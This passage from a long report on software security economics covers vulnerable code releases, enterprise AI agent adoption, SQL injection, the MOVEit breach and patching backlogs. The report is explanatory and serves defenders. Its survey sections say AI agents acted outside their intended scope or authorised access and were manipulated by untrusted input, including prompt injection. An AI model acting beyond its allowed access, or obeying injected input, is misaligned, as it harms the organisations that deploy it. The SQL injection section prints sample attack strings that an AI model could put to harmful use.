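The last answer describes a firm that did not know about the flaw when it released the code, so the 75% probably includes some unknowing releases. The first describes a considered decision to accept the risk, at least if someone checked that the other protections worked. Even hoping that nobody finds the flaw usually works, since attackers never use most known flaws. But a firm that merely hopes has not checked which flaws attackers are using, and that information is free in the KEV catalogue.

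The share of answers citing deadlines fell from 54% in 2020 to 27% in 2026, but the two surveys questioned different people and appear to have offered different lists of reasons. The Cypress survey suggests why firms find flaws late. In it, 57% of respondents said their organisation waits until just before deployment to involve security staff, and only 36% said it involves them at the planning stage. Fixing a flaw found that late can delay the release, as with the one the booking-software company found on a Wednesday.

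Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) reports that 95% of chief information security officers (CISOs) felt pressure to suppress or delay these issues when business deadlines were at stake. This suggests that the internal conflict missing from Gordon and Loeb's model is common. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the vulnerable releases to that pressure, but the reasons in the table only partly support this, since just over a quarter of respondents named a deadline. "Pressure" could also mean anything from a colleague's complaint to an order from the chief executive.

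Checkmarx also reports that 47% of companies where AI writes more than 80% of production code ship known vulnerabilities, compared with 14% of companies where it writes 20% or less. Both shares are far below 75%, so they presumably count a stricter answer such as "often". AI-written code may not be the cause of the difference, because a company in a hurry may both use more AI and leave more flaws unfixed.

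### What developers say

Academic researchers have put similar questions to developers. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, draw on a worldwide survey that closed in January 2022. They note that earlier studies often relied on paid panels, which do not always check who is answering. They recruited mainly by asking more than 350 popular programming experts to post the survey, and at least 50 did. Of the 1,048 frequent coders who replied, 86 failed the screening tests, leaving 962. Recruiting this way has its own bias, since people who follow programming experts online may care more about good practice than most developers do.

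The survey listed 12 common security activities, such as having security-aware colleagues inspect the code or hiring outsiders to attack the product. About 60% of respondents recognised six or fewer at their own workplace, and about 5% recognised none. Only about 23 respondents recognised all 12. Of these, 91% said their team gave security a lot or a great deal of priority, yet 59% spent about two hours a week or less on it. Ryan and colleagues point out that these developers may do security work so routinely that they do not count the time separately.

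The findings about the whole sample are firmer. Just over 60% said nobody had ever offered them training in software security or privacy. Among those working in organisations, about 65% had a lot or a great deal of interest in writing secure code, but only 22% claimed that much knowledge of how to do it. More than half of the respondents whose code had suffered a breach reported lasting improvements, but about a quarter of the individuals and teams changed nothing, and the rest gave up their improvements within a few months.

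Ryan and colleagues did not survey managers, so they cannot say directly whether managers and developers agree about priorities. They argue that organisations often claim to put security first without supplying time or training. They cite an earlier survey of 123 North American developers, which found that the strongest deterrents to secure coding were a belief that it was irrelevant and "competing priorities and no plan". Many developers seem to work for managers who say that security matters but leave it out of the schedule, and neither survey suggests that developers simply don't care. Hearing only the developers' side may exaggerate the problem with managers.

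One survey did ask executives and staff the same question, but about AI. The software company OpenText paid the Ponemon Institute to survey 1,878 IT and security practitioners, according to Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*. Among top executives, 65% said their organisation had tools or processes to respond when misuse leads to data leaks and prompt injection, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. Staff probably know better, because they would have to use the tools.

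### Plans for agents and readiness to secure them

All the surveys of agents come from companies that sell security products, data-management tools or advice, or from industry bodies that such companies sponsor.

Cisco (2026) reports that 83% of the organisations it surveyed had planned to deploy AI agents, while only 29% felt truly ready to do so securely. Cisco dates this to the start of 2025, but the 83% also appears in Cisco (2025), an October 2025 announcement of a survey of 8,000 senior business and IT leaders. In that survey, 31% said they were fully equipped to control and secure agents, and 29% was the share that built AI into their security and identity systems. The 29% in the 2026 report may therefore come from a different question or survey. Whether the figure is 29% or 31%, roughly three in ten firms felt ready.

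Subtracting 31 from 83 does not show that half of all firms were about to deploy agents they could not secure. A firm can plan to deploy an agent once it is ready, and many seem to be waiting. In Cisco's *Agentic AI Infographic* (2026), only 5% of organisations were running agents in production, and Cisco gives security concerns as the reason. Other surveys put adoption far higher:

- In the Ponemon survey, 38% had fully or partially adopted agents.
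- Proofpoint (2026), an email-security company, found that 76% were piloting or rolling them out.
- Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, found that 46% were already scaling agents across several departments, but it questioned only organisations that were deploying or evaluating them.

These surveys measured different stages of adoption and probably used different definitions of an agent. Ponemon's definition covered only software that can "learn on its own", which would exclude many tools that vendors call agents.

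The EMA survey, commissioned by the security company Cequence, has the most detail on authority exposure. It covered 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the access the task requires (least privilege), and only 34% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it tried to act. In Choi's model, a firm that underestimates how severe a breach would be deploys agents far too widely. The gap between 94% and 33% is the closest these surveys come to showing that managers make that mistake, although some firms may keep access reasonably narrow through periodic reviews.

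Firms also know little about the AI that their suppliers use. The insurer QBE found that 75% of UK businesses worried about suppliers' AI, but only 28% of those using AI themselves had taken steps to assess or audit it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anderson's argument about used cars applies here, because a supplier gains little from securing its agents if few customers check.

Deloitte sells consulting rather than scanners. In its 2026 survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, 21% said their organisation had a mature system for governing agents. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as mature, as Cisco's respondents did with "ready".

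### What counts as an incident

Four surveys asked about trouble with AI, and the share reporting it rose from 42% to 88% as the definition widened.

| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | A suspicious or confirmed AI-related incident | 42% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
| EMA | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access, including near misses | 65% |
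| AvePoint | At least one item from a list of agent "breaches", including poor record-keeping | 88% |

Proofpoint surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in January 2026. Its headline finding was that half of the organisations with AI security controls had suffered a confirmed or suspected AI-related incident. Overall, 63% of organisations had controls and 42% had an incident, which implies a rate of about 28% among those without controls. The rate is probably higher among firms with controls because they use more AI and notice more of what goes wrong, so the survey cannot show whether the controls work. The incidents also did not necessarily involve agents. Among firms reporting one, 67% saw threats in email and 53% saw them in AI assistants or agents. The sample leaned towards senior leaders at larger enterprises, according to TechInformed.

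Most of the respondents in EMA's 65% caught the problem before it had measurable impact. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that about 36% of all respondents did so, while 29% saw measurable impact on the organisation. With 202 respondents, the 65% could be off by about seven points either way, even if the sample was perfectly random. An agent that opens the wrong folder because of a badly written instruction would count as acting out of scope, even without an attack. The figure could also be too low, because 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents and could not know what all of them had done.

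In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 8% of organisations said their agents never exceed intended permissions. About a third of EMA's respondents reported no out-of-scope action. Much of that difference may come from how the questions were worded, since a manager who knows of no such action may still hesitate to say "never".

AvePoint, which sells data-management software, commissioned the survey behind the 88%, according to Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) includes a record-keeping weakness in its list of breaches, namely insufficient logging that made an incident harder to investigate. Half of respondents said that malicious or untrusted input had manipulated their agents. That item covers "unverified external data" as well as prompt injection, so it does not mean that attackers had hijacked agents at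 half of these organisations.

### Delays and cancelled pilots

The AvePoint survey also contains the best evidence that firms consider the risks before adopting agents. Osterman questioned 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes, and 86% said their organisation had delayed deploying agents because of data-security or data-management risks. The average delay was 5.92 months. About 57% of all respondents reported a delay of up to six months, and 29% reported a longer one.

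These firms may have been cautious for reasons other than fear of attack. "Data management" covers messy and outdated files as well as security, and poor data would delay an agent even if nobody attacked it. The answer also depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate question about what organisations had done over the past year to address security concerns with agents, no more than about 40% said they had delayed the rollout. That question's longer list of choices and one-year limit probably explain part of the gap.

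AvePoint also has an interest in this result, since firms that blame their delays on poorly managed data are likely customers. Still, other sponsors report the same caution. In the Ponemon survey, the most common reason for not adopting agents was a lack of proper controls, cited by 43%. Apono, which sells access management tools, reports that security and data concerns had affected agent projects at 98% of respondents' organisations, according to 24x7. That figure is a poor measure of how much firms held back, because it counts any firm that slowed a project, narrowed it or added a review step.

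Delays are also temporary, and AvePoint's respondents estimated that 47% of employees already relied on agents at least weekly. The delay figures don't show whether firms used the extra months to restrict their agents' access. Stopping a project doesn't always remove its risk either. EMA's respondents said that about 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or ended, with security concerns a major factor in almost half of those cases. According to Cequence, many of those agents had real access to company systems, and nobody revoked their credentials when the pilot stopped.

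## SQL injection: how common a fixable flaw remains

Survey respondents may not admit how often they release vulnerable code, but researchers can read the code itself. SQL injection is a useful test because the standard fix takes a developer almost no extra effort when writing new code and has been widely available for more than 20 years. If companies left flaws in place only when fixing them took a lot of work, SQL injection would be very rare.

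### How the attack works and what stops it

Suppose the dental booking software has a page where patients type their surname to see their appointments. SQL is the language that programs use to give commands to databases. The developer builds the command by joining the typed surname to some fixed text:

`"SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE surname = '" + typed + "'"`

If a patient types Jones, the database receives a harmless request for every appointment under that name:

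`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE surname = 'Jones'`

An attacker types `' OR 1=1--` instead, a standard example that Chembakottu and Robillard (2025), in *A Survey of Web Application Security Tutorials*, also use. The database now receives this:

`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE surname = '' OR 1=1--'`

The attacker's quotation mark ends the surname early, so the database reads what follows as part of the command. One always equals one, so every row in the table meets the condition. The two hyphens make the database ignore the leftover quotation mark, and the attacker sees every patient's appointments. The apostrophe in a name like O'Brien would trigger the same bug by accident, and the database would probably return an error.

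With a prepared statement, the developer writes a question mark where the surname should go:

`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE surname = ?`

The program sends this command to the database and passes the surname separately. The database treats whatever the attacker types only as a surname, so it looks for a patient called `' OR 1=1--` and finds nobody. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix so far.

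Some developers try to clean the typed text instead, for example by removing quotation marks. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a CISA and FBI alert for software makers, warns that such cleaning is brittle and that attackers can often get around it. *Large-Scale Analysis of GitHub and CVEs to Determine Prevalence of SQL Concatenations* (Dennis, Dehaan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the website-building software WordPress. The documentation for its function `esc_like` says that developers must treat the result again before putting it into a command, although the function's name suggests that it makes text safe. Cleaning can also fail later, when a program stores the cleaned text and another part joins it into a new command without cleaning it again.

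### A ten-year gap before the attacks

On Christmas Day 1998, the hacker magazine *Phrack* published what is probably the first public description of SQL injection, according to eWeek (2009). MySQL, a widely used open-source database, added prepared statements in version 4.1. The developers released a test version in June 2004, and Network Computing's *MySQL Update Ready To Roll* (2004) reports that the company declared 4.1 ready for real use that October.

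Tom Cross, a research manager at IBM, told eWeek in late 2009 that criminals had learned to exploit SQL injection broadly only in the previous year or year and a half. A manager who looked at losses in 2004 would therefore have seen little reason to pay for rewriting old code, and developers kept building queries by joining strings for about four more years before the widespread attacks began. As with the optimistic firm in Choi's model, a quiet period looked like evidence of safety. David C thinks the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves.

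### Joined commands on GitHub

Dennis and colleagues measured how often developers still build SQL commands by joining strings, using public code on GitHub. They searched for Java, PHP and C# files that call each language's most popular function for running a database command, and downloaded 4,762,175 files from 944,316 projects. After removing duplicates and files that contained no SQL, they used a program to search the remaining files, about 2.9 million, for commands built by joining strings.

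| Language | Files containing SQL | Share with a joined command | Share of those that join in a table or column name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 1,273,078 | 42% | 27% |
| PHP | 1,083,294 | 91% | 6% |
| C# | 526,921 | 56% | 22% |

The researchers had hoped to count files that used prepared statements, but found that a call to the function that creates them was little evidence of proper use. Developers often called it but still joined the user's text into the command, without any placeholders.

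A command built by joining pieces of text is dangerous only if an attacker can influence one of the pieces, so joining fixed text is safe. Dennis and colleagues read 1,155 files by hand and found that about half used fixed values or cleaned the input. The rest took values from users or from other files, so they might be vulnerable.

The percentages also don't describe working websites, because GitHub hosts abandoned projects and homework alongside commercial code. The sample probably misses much of the code with the safest defaults, since a project that leaves its database commands to a framework may never call the function the researchers searched for. The study is a single snapshot, so it can't show whether the unsafe method has become rarer, but it does show that many developers who write their own database commands still use it.

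### What a prepared statement cannot carry

A placeholder can stand for a value, such as a surname, but not for the name of a table or column. Those names are part of the command itself, and Dennis and colleagues know of no public version of prepared statements that accepts them separately. Suppose patients can choose whether to sort their appointments by date or by dentist. The developer has to join the chosen column into the command:

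`"SELECT * FROM appointments ORDER BY " + column`

An attacker can alter what the browser sends and submit `date, SLEEP(1000)`, which makes the database pause for 1,000 seconds. The attacker could also steal data with more elaborate text. The safe approach is to compare the request with a fixed list of permitted column names and reject anything else. Some developers noted in their code that prepared statements didn't accept names and tried to neutralise special characters by hand, a method that often fails.

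The researchers installed and attacked a sample of programs that joined such names into their queries, spending no more than two hours on each. They broke into 20 of the 88 web applications this way: 15 of 40 in PHP, 4 of 21 in Java and 1 of 27 in C#. They also happened to find ordinary SQL injection in 25 other programs. Of the 40 PHP applications, 29 were vulnerable to one kind of attack or the other. Sqlmap, a popular tool that searches for SQL injection automatically, failed to find three of the holes, so a company that relied on it would have missed them.

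The researchers estimate that about 62,000 of the GitHub files, or roughly 2% of all the files containing SQL, are exploitable through a table or column name. New cases keep appearing, such as a critical flaw of this kind in the accounting program FacturaScripts, which the vulnerability database GCVE listed in February 2026.

This gap explains only a small part of the problem. Only 15% of the files that built SQL commands by joining strings inserted a table or column name that way. Dennis and colleagues also read all 1,775 SQL injection reports published in the CVE catalogue in 2022. Of those with enough detail to classify, about 9% involved injection through a table or column name, and prepared statements would have prevented the rest. Many of the vulnerable programs already used a library that supported prepared statements.

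In large programs, the flaw often came from a single command that a developer had missed. If a program contains 500 database commands and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being written safely, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 39%. A company can therefore train its staff well, use the right method almost everywhere and still sell a vulnerable product.

### Second place in the ranking, and few known attacks

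MITRE ranks types of flaw every year by how many CVE records they account for and how severe those records are on average. SQL injection rose from third place to second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which drew on 39,080 CVE records. The number of SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 in a year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). MITRE had apparently not issued a 2026 ranking by 28 October 2026, when the menu of its *CWE List Version 5.0* still pointed to the 2025 lists.

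Attackers seem much less interested in SQL injection than its position in the 2025 ranking suggests. Only four of the SQL injection records in that ranking appear in KEV. OS command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as an operating-system command, ranked ninth but had 20 KEV entries. When MITRE ranked only exploited flaws, using 182 KEV records, SQL injection did not reach the top ten. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* suggests that such differences may arise because scanning tools find some types of flaw easily, which inflates the number of reports. Other possible reasons are that attackers prefer flaws that let them run their own programs, and that defenders notice some attacks more readily than others.

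David C goes further and writes that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites". He credits better defaults and methods, which followed a decade of breaches, but gives no figures. His statement, MITRE's ranking and the GitHub study could all be right because they describe different things, though his statement seems to contradict the ranking, and the study even more.

A CVE record normally describes a flaw in a product that many people can install. A flaw in a WordPress add-on with 50 users adds one record, and so does a flaw in a program that thousands of companies run. According to Dennis and colleagues, most of the 2022 reports concerned WordPress applications. A flaw in the code that a shop wrote for its own website usually adds no record, although this is the kind of flaw David C has in mind.

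The number of records also depends on how hard people look for flaws. SQL injection reports rose from 741 in 2021 to 1,789 in 2022, too large an increase in one year to be explained by developers becoming more careless. Suppose the share of programs with the flaw fell from 20% to 4%. Researchers who examined ten times as many programs as before would still report twice as many flaws. GCVE's running total had reached 28,615 by September 2026, but a running total can only grow, so it doesn't show whether the flaw is becoming rarer.

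KEV has the opposite bias. It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and it counts flaws rather than victims, so one SQL injection flaw that harmed thousands of organisations in 2023 appears as a single entry.

### MOVEit

Progress Software sells MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to exchange sensitive files. On 27 May 2023 the criminal group Clop began exploiting a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in it, according to FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023). The attackers installed a hidden web page on victims' servers and used it to steal data from MOVEit's databases.

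Progress disclosed the flaw and released a patch on 31 May, four days after the attacks began. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,095 affected organisations and about 62 million affected people, according to TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations*. A later report by Cybersecurity Dive put the number of organisations above 2,650 and said researchers had found five more flaws in the product. Clop may have made up to $100 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws*.

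These accounts contain no evidence that Progress knew about this particular bug before the attack. But it almost certainly knew about this type of bug, which *Phrack* had described more than 24 years earlier and for which MySQL had offered a remedy since 2004. Progress failed to make sure that its developers always used the safe method.

MOVEit's customers had even less chance of knowing about the flaw, because they couldn't inspect the code and relied on certifications instead. The product met the compliance rules of several government agencies and heavily regulated industries, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that these certifications made it popular with organisations holding sensitive data. Certification did not solve the used-car problem Anderson describes, in which buyers can't judge quality for themselves. The 62 million people whose data Clop took were mostly not Progress's customers,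 so the harm to them was largely an externality. Prompt patching would not have protected the organisations that Clop reached in the first four days, but careful review by Progress before release might have.

### Whether tutorials, safer tools or official appeals helped

Many developers learn from free pages online, so bad teaching is one possible reason SQL injection survives. Chembakottu and Robillard collected 132 web security tutorials by running 21 searches and keeping the most prominent results. Companies selling something had written 73% of the tutorials. Only 26 contained code, and only three included an example a reader could run. A developer who reads "validate user input" in such a tutorial may still not know how to write a safe command.

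Some tutorials teach the flaw. Dennis and colleagues describe one from the site PHPZag, about building a table that visitors can edit and sort, which received a CVE number in 2020. Its code inserts the visitor's chosen column into the database command before passing the command to the function for prepared statements. A reader who copied it could easily believe that the program was protected. Neither study tracked what readers built afterwards, so they show that poor examples exist but not how many vulnerable programs came from them.

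There is a better case that safer programming tools reduced the problem. One kind, an object-relational mapping library, lets a developer ask for records in ordinary code and writes the SQL itself, so the developer doesn't have to build commands by joining text. David C's explanation for the decline relies on defaults like this. The GitHub figures are some indirect evidence that convenience matters. Joined commands were most common in PHP and least common in Java. PHP and C# let developers place a variable directly inside a piece of text, whereas Java did not support this natively. But the three languages also attract different developers and kinds of project, which could also explain the difference. Safer tools can have vulnerabilities too, and Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 CVE as a reason not to trust these libraries blindly. None of this evidence compares the same websites before and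 after they adopted a safer framework, which would be much better evidence.

In March 2024, CISA and the FBI responded to the MOVEit attacks with an alert urging senior executives at software vendors to order a formal review of their code. The agencies told customers to ask vendors whether they had done one. They also wanted vendors to give developers libraries in which the safe method is the default, and to check every proposed code change for commands built by joining in user input. That check would catch the one missed command in 500. The alert was advice and set no penalty for vendors that ignored it.

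SQL injection climbed MITRE's ranking after the alert, but this is weak evidence that the alert failed. The total number of CVE records was rising anyway. The alert also asked vendors to label their own records with the type of flaw, and the share of all records labelled by their publisher rose from 53% to 67% between the 2024 and 2025 rankings. The number of flaws labelled as SQL injection might therefore have risen even if vendors had done what CISA asked.

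CISA's own later figures show little sign that the appeals to vendors worked. In an August 2026 review, CISA found that 41.5% of KEV entries belonged to "stubborn" types of flaw that had appeared in MITRE's ranking nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) adds that years of voluntary pledges by software makers had underdelivered and that the review did not explain why. The appeals may have helped a little, since nobody knows how many flaws vendors would have released without them, but any effect was too small to stand out in these counts.

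In the same month, CISA added another SQL injection flaw to KEV, in Metabase, a program companies use to analyse their data. Attackers had found the flaw before a patch existed. They could become administrators without a password and copy sensitive information, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Metabase automatically patched the copies on its own cloud service, but customers who ran the program on their own servers had to install the update themselves.

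## Unpatched software and security debt: how fast known flaws are fixed

Many companies take months to install a patch like the one for Metabase. Several firms that sell security scanning publish figures on how long patching takes. Their customers pay to look for flaws, so they are probably more careful than most companies, but the firms benefit from alarming results.

### What the scans find

Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) covers tens of thousands of applications at companies that use Datadog's scanner for third-party components. Known exploitable flaws affected 40% of all services, and 87% of the companies had at least one affected service. A service is a program that runs as one part of a larger system, such as the part of a booking site that sends reminders. The 87% figure adds little, because if each service had an independent 40% chance of a flaw, a company with only four services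 would have an 87% chance of at least one. Datadog drew its list of exploitable flaws from several sources, including a public collection of attack code, so attackers have not necessarily used all of them.

The median component was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 a year earlier. Datadog explains that upgrading takes more work once a program has fallen several versions behind, so teams put it off again. But installing every update immediately is also risky, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into new versions. Datadog found that 1.6% of organisations using npm, the main source of JavaScript components, had used a malicious component in the past year. It suggests that waiting a week before installing new versions would avoid most malicious ones.

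Edgescan tests its customers' systems and has experts check the serious findings. According to Help Net Security's *Download* (2025), larger enterprises in Edgescan's 2025 data left 45.4% of the flaws found in a 12-month period unresolved. The average repair took 63 days at software companies and 104 days in construction. In Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026), the unresolved share at enterprises with at least 1,000 employees was 37%, and the average repair in construction had risen to 123 days. Some of the unresolved flaws had been found only recently. If every repair took exactly 60 days, about one in six of a year's flaws would still be open on 31 December. The average repair times leave out flaws that nobody has repaired, so they understate how long companies take.

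Veracode scans the code of applications, including those of commercial suppliers and open-source projects. Its 2026 data cover 1.6 million applications. The share of organisations with security debt rose from 74% to 82% in a year, and the share with critical debt, meaning old flaws that are both severe and highly exploitable, rose from 50% to 60%. Veracode also measured how long flaws stay open. Half are still open after 243 days, slightly better than the 252 days of the year before. If companies went on fixing the remaining flaws at that pace, few would last for years, but many do:

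| Age of flaw | Still open, according to Veracode | Still open if repair continued at the early pace |
|---|---|---|
| 243 days | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 42% | 35% |
| 2 years | 28% | 12% |
| 5 years | 10% | 0.5% |

Companies fix some flaws fairly soon and seem almost to give up on others. Third-party components account for 9% of all security debt but 66% of critical debt. They can be hard to replace because other components often rely on them and may break when they are updated.

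### How a backlog grows

Suppose a company finds 100 new flaws a month and has enough staff to fix 80, so its backlog grows by 20 a month. If its developers then use AI to write far more code, and the number of new flaws doubles to 200 a month, the backlog grows by 120 a month. That is six times as fast, because the company has no capacity to fix the additional flaws. To stop the growth, it would have to fix 150% more flaws a month, compared with 25% more before the change.

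AI can also help with repairs. If it doubled the company's capacity to 160 a month, the backlog would still grow by 480 a year, twice the original rate. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, doubts that repair will keep up with discovery. Research systems produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks, but those flaws come with a known trigger and a set of tests. Much of the remaining work is checking what a patch might break, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to install it. He concedes that nobody has published a breakdown of the effort these steps take, so his claim that writing the patch is seldom the slow part is argued rather than measured.

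Nobody knows whether AI-written code doubles the number of flaws, and Veracode did not measure its effect. But AI also finds flaws in existing code. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), describes programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, including the one for the data-transfer tool cURL, closing because they could not handle the backlog.

The example also assumes that the company fixes the same number of flaws each month, however many are waiting. Veracode puts the median organisation's capacity at about 10% of its flaws a month. If the company instead fixed 10% of its open flaws each month, the backlog would level off at 1,000, when monthly fixes matched the 100 new flaws. Doubling the number of new flaws would raise that level to 2,000.

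Real companies seem to fall between these two cases. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion repair records from the scanning company Qualys, each covering one flaw from the KEV catalogue on one machine. The number of records rose by 78%, from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025, partly because Qualys covered more organisations. The share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%, so companies closed about 59% more records within that time and still fell behind.

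### The case for leaving most flaws alone

A growing backlog does little harm if attackers never use the flaws in it. By CISA's count, attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws. Help Net Security reports that 768 CVEs had their first publicly known attack in 2024, equal to about 2% of the 40,009 published that year. The company in the example can fix 80 flaws a month, so it could fix the two to four that attackers are likely to use if it knew which ones they were.

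The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a free public model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a team that fixed the 7.3% of CVEs with the highest scores would cover 82% of those that attackers used. A team that ranked flaws by severity would have to fix 58.1% of all CVEs to cover as many.

Suppose the example company's 1,200 flaws a year are typical and attackers somewhere use 4% of them, or 48. If the company followed EPSS, it would catch about 39 of the 48 with about 88 repairs, little more than one month's work. Ranking by severity would take about 697 repairs to catch as many. Attackers might never use the remaining nine or so against this company.

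Datadog's results support the same approach. The company recalculated the severity of flaws rated critical to account for whether the service was in use, whether it was reachable from the internet and how likely an attack was, and only 18% were still critical. A manager who ignores most alerts can therefore be acting sensibly, and CISA's 2026 rules for federal agencies also reflect this.

This defence doesn't cover most flaws in code that companies write for themselves, because EPSS and KEV include only flaws with CVE numbers. About 91% of the security debt Veracode found was in the organisations' own code. KEV can also miss attacks aimed at a few targets, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025).

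Sistany objects that the flaws left behind are not a random sample, because teams fix the easy ones first. The harder ones often involve something the rest of the system depends on, such as a wrong decision about which parts should trust each other, and attackers may value them for the same reason. He admits that some of the bugs attackers value most are easy to fix. Still, his account fits Veracode's finding that some flaws remain unfixed for a long time.

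A judgement that attackers won't bother can also go out of date. Under the Common Criteria scheme, a product with known flaws can be certified if exploiting them would take more time and skill than the certificate covers. AI reduces the time and skill needed, but evaluators revisit certificates when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks become easier.

### Do companies fix the flaws that attackers use?

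Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Excluding employees' errors and misuse, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches where the route was known, more than by any other route. The year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, vulnerabilities accounted for 20% of breaches, behind stolen or guessed credentials at 22%. The share for credentials then fell to 13%.

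The rise to 31% does not refute the case for selective repair, because a few flaws can cause many breaches and the figure includes attacks that came before any patch existed. But selective repair depends on companies fixing the few flaws that attackers do use, and their record is poor. KEV flaws are the easiest to prioritise because the list is public, yet organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Sistany, citing the same research, reports that the share left completely untouched rose from 12% to 16%.

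Verizon also found that the median organisation had 50% more KEV flaws to patch than the year before, so a shortage of staff explains some of the decline. Poor choices about what to fix first may explain some of it too. Edgescan's customers fixed serious flaws sooner when they were more likely to be exploited, but still took an average of 134 days for those with an EPSS score above 70%, compared with 210 days for those below 10%. Edgescan concludes that companies still rank flaws mainly by severity.

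Attackers, meanwhile, are moving faster. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) cites figures from Google's threat researchers showing that attackers first used a flaw, on average, one day before its patch was released in 2024 and seven days before in 2025. These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, and a few flaws exploited long before their patches can skew them toward earlier dates.

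Qualys also examined 52 flaws with detailed records of the first attack. For 88% of them, the average organisation took longer to apply the patch than attackers took to exploit the flaw. That figure overstates how much slow patching matters, because attackers had exploited 29 of the 52 by the day of disclosure, before any customer could have patched. The average organisation patched about 17 of the other 23 after the first attack. Qualys acknowledges that the sample probably leans towards well-known flaws.

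A company may be accepting a risk when it leaves a flaw open after disclosure, but not when it is attacked before disclosure and had no way of knowing about the flaw. Attackers began using a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE network software 30 days before its disclosure, and organisations took an average of 263 days to close it. For most of that time, both the flaw and the attacks were public knowledge.

Waiting to see which flaws attackers choose is also becoming riskier. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in KEV fell from 8.5 days to 5, though this may only mean that CISA became quicker at listing flaws. Qualys' customers fixed 12.1% of their KEV cases before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6% the year before. Most flaws can still wait, but a company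 that lets them wait has to fix the dangerous few within days, and most take weeks or months.

### Federal deadlines for KEV flaws

BOD 22-01, the 2021 directive that created KEV, required US federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, usually two to three weeks. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports a range from one week to six months. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The Register reports that CISA has admitted agencies miss some deadlines.

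The deadlines did not bind private firms. Bitsight (2024), which rates companies' security, studied repair times at 1.4 million organisations. The median time to fix a KEV flaw was 174 days, as The Record reports, compared with 621 days for other flaws. The 174 days cannot be fairly compared with the agencies' three weeks, which was a deadline, without the agencies' actual repair times for the same flaws.

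The gap between 174 and 621 days doesn't prove that the list made private firms faster either. A flaw that attackers are using gets news coverage and vendor warnings whether or not CISA lists it. Bitsight found that companies fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but it found almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. If firms were following the list itself, they should have fixed the listed medium-severity flaws faster too.

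The 174 days are also much longer than Verizon's 43 and the nine days Abbasi gives as the median closure time at Qualys' customers. The nine days cover individual machines and leave out flaws that nobody closed, while Verizon's 43 days run until a company has fixed the flaw completely. Bitsight's much larger group probably includes many organisations that don't scan their systems at all.

Qualys' customers fixed KEV flaws faster in 2023 than in 2022, and faster again in 2024, but slowed to the 2023 level in 2025. The directive was in force throughout, so it may have helped at first, but it did not keep private firms from slowing down when the number of flaws surged.

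A warning without a deadline may achieve even less. Researchers scanned 129 French maritime organisations from outside in March 2026 and emailed a single report of the problems to 43 of them. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) reports that a second scan in November found no measurable difference in repairs between organisations that had received a report and those that had not. The comparison covered only 79 serious findings, so it could have missed a modest effect.

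Under BOD 26-04, which replaced the 2021 directive in June 2026, the deadline for fixing a flaw can now run from the day an agency's own scan records it, if that comes before the KEV listing. Sistany points out that a rule like this can tempt organisations to look for fewer flaws. Agencies' systems report their flaws to CISA automatically, which reduces the temptation because CISA can see when an agency stops looking. No regulator can similarly see the flaws that software vendors find in their own products. However, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has made new rules on finding and repairing flaws mandatory for the vendors it covers by 7 December 2026.

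## Default passwords on connected devices, before and after they were banned

Laws on default passwords bind the company that makes the device, whereas federal patching deadlines bind the agencies that run the software. The company can't overlook the practice these laws forbid, because somebody there has to choose the password. If a rule can end any known insecure practice, it should be able to end this one.

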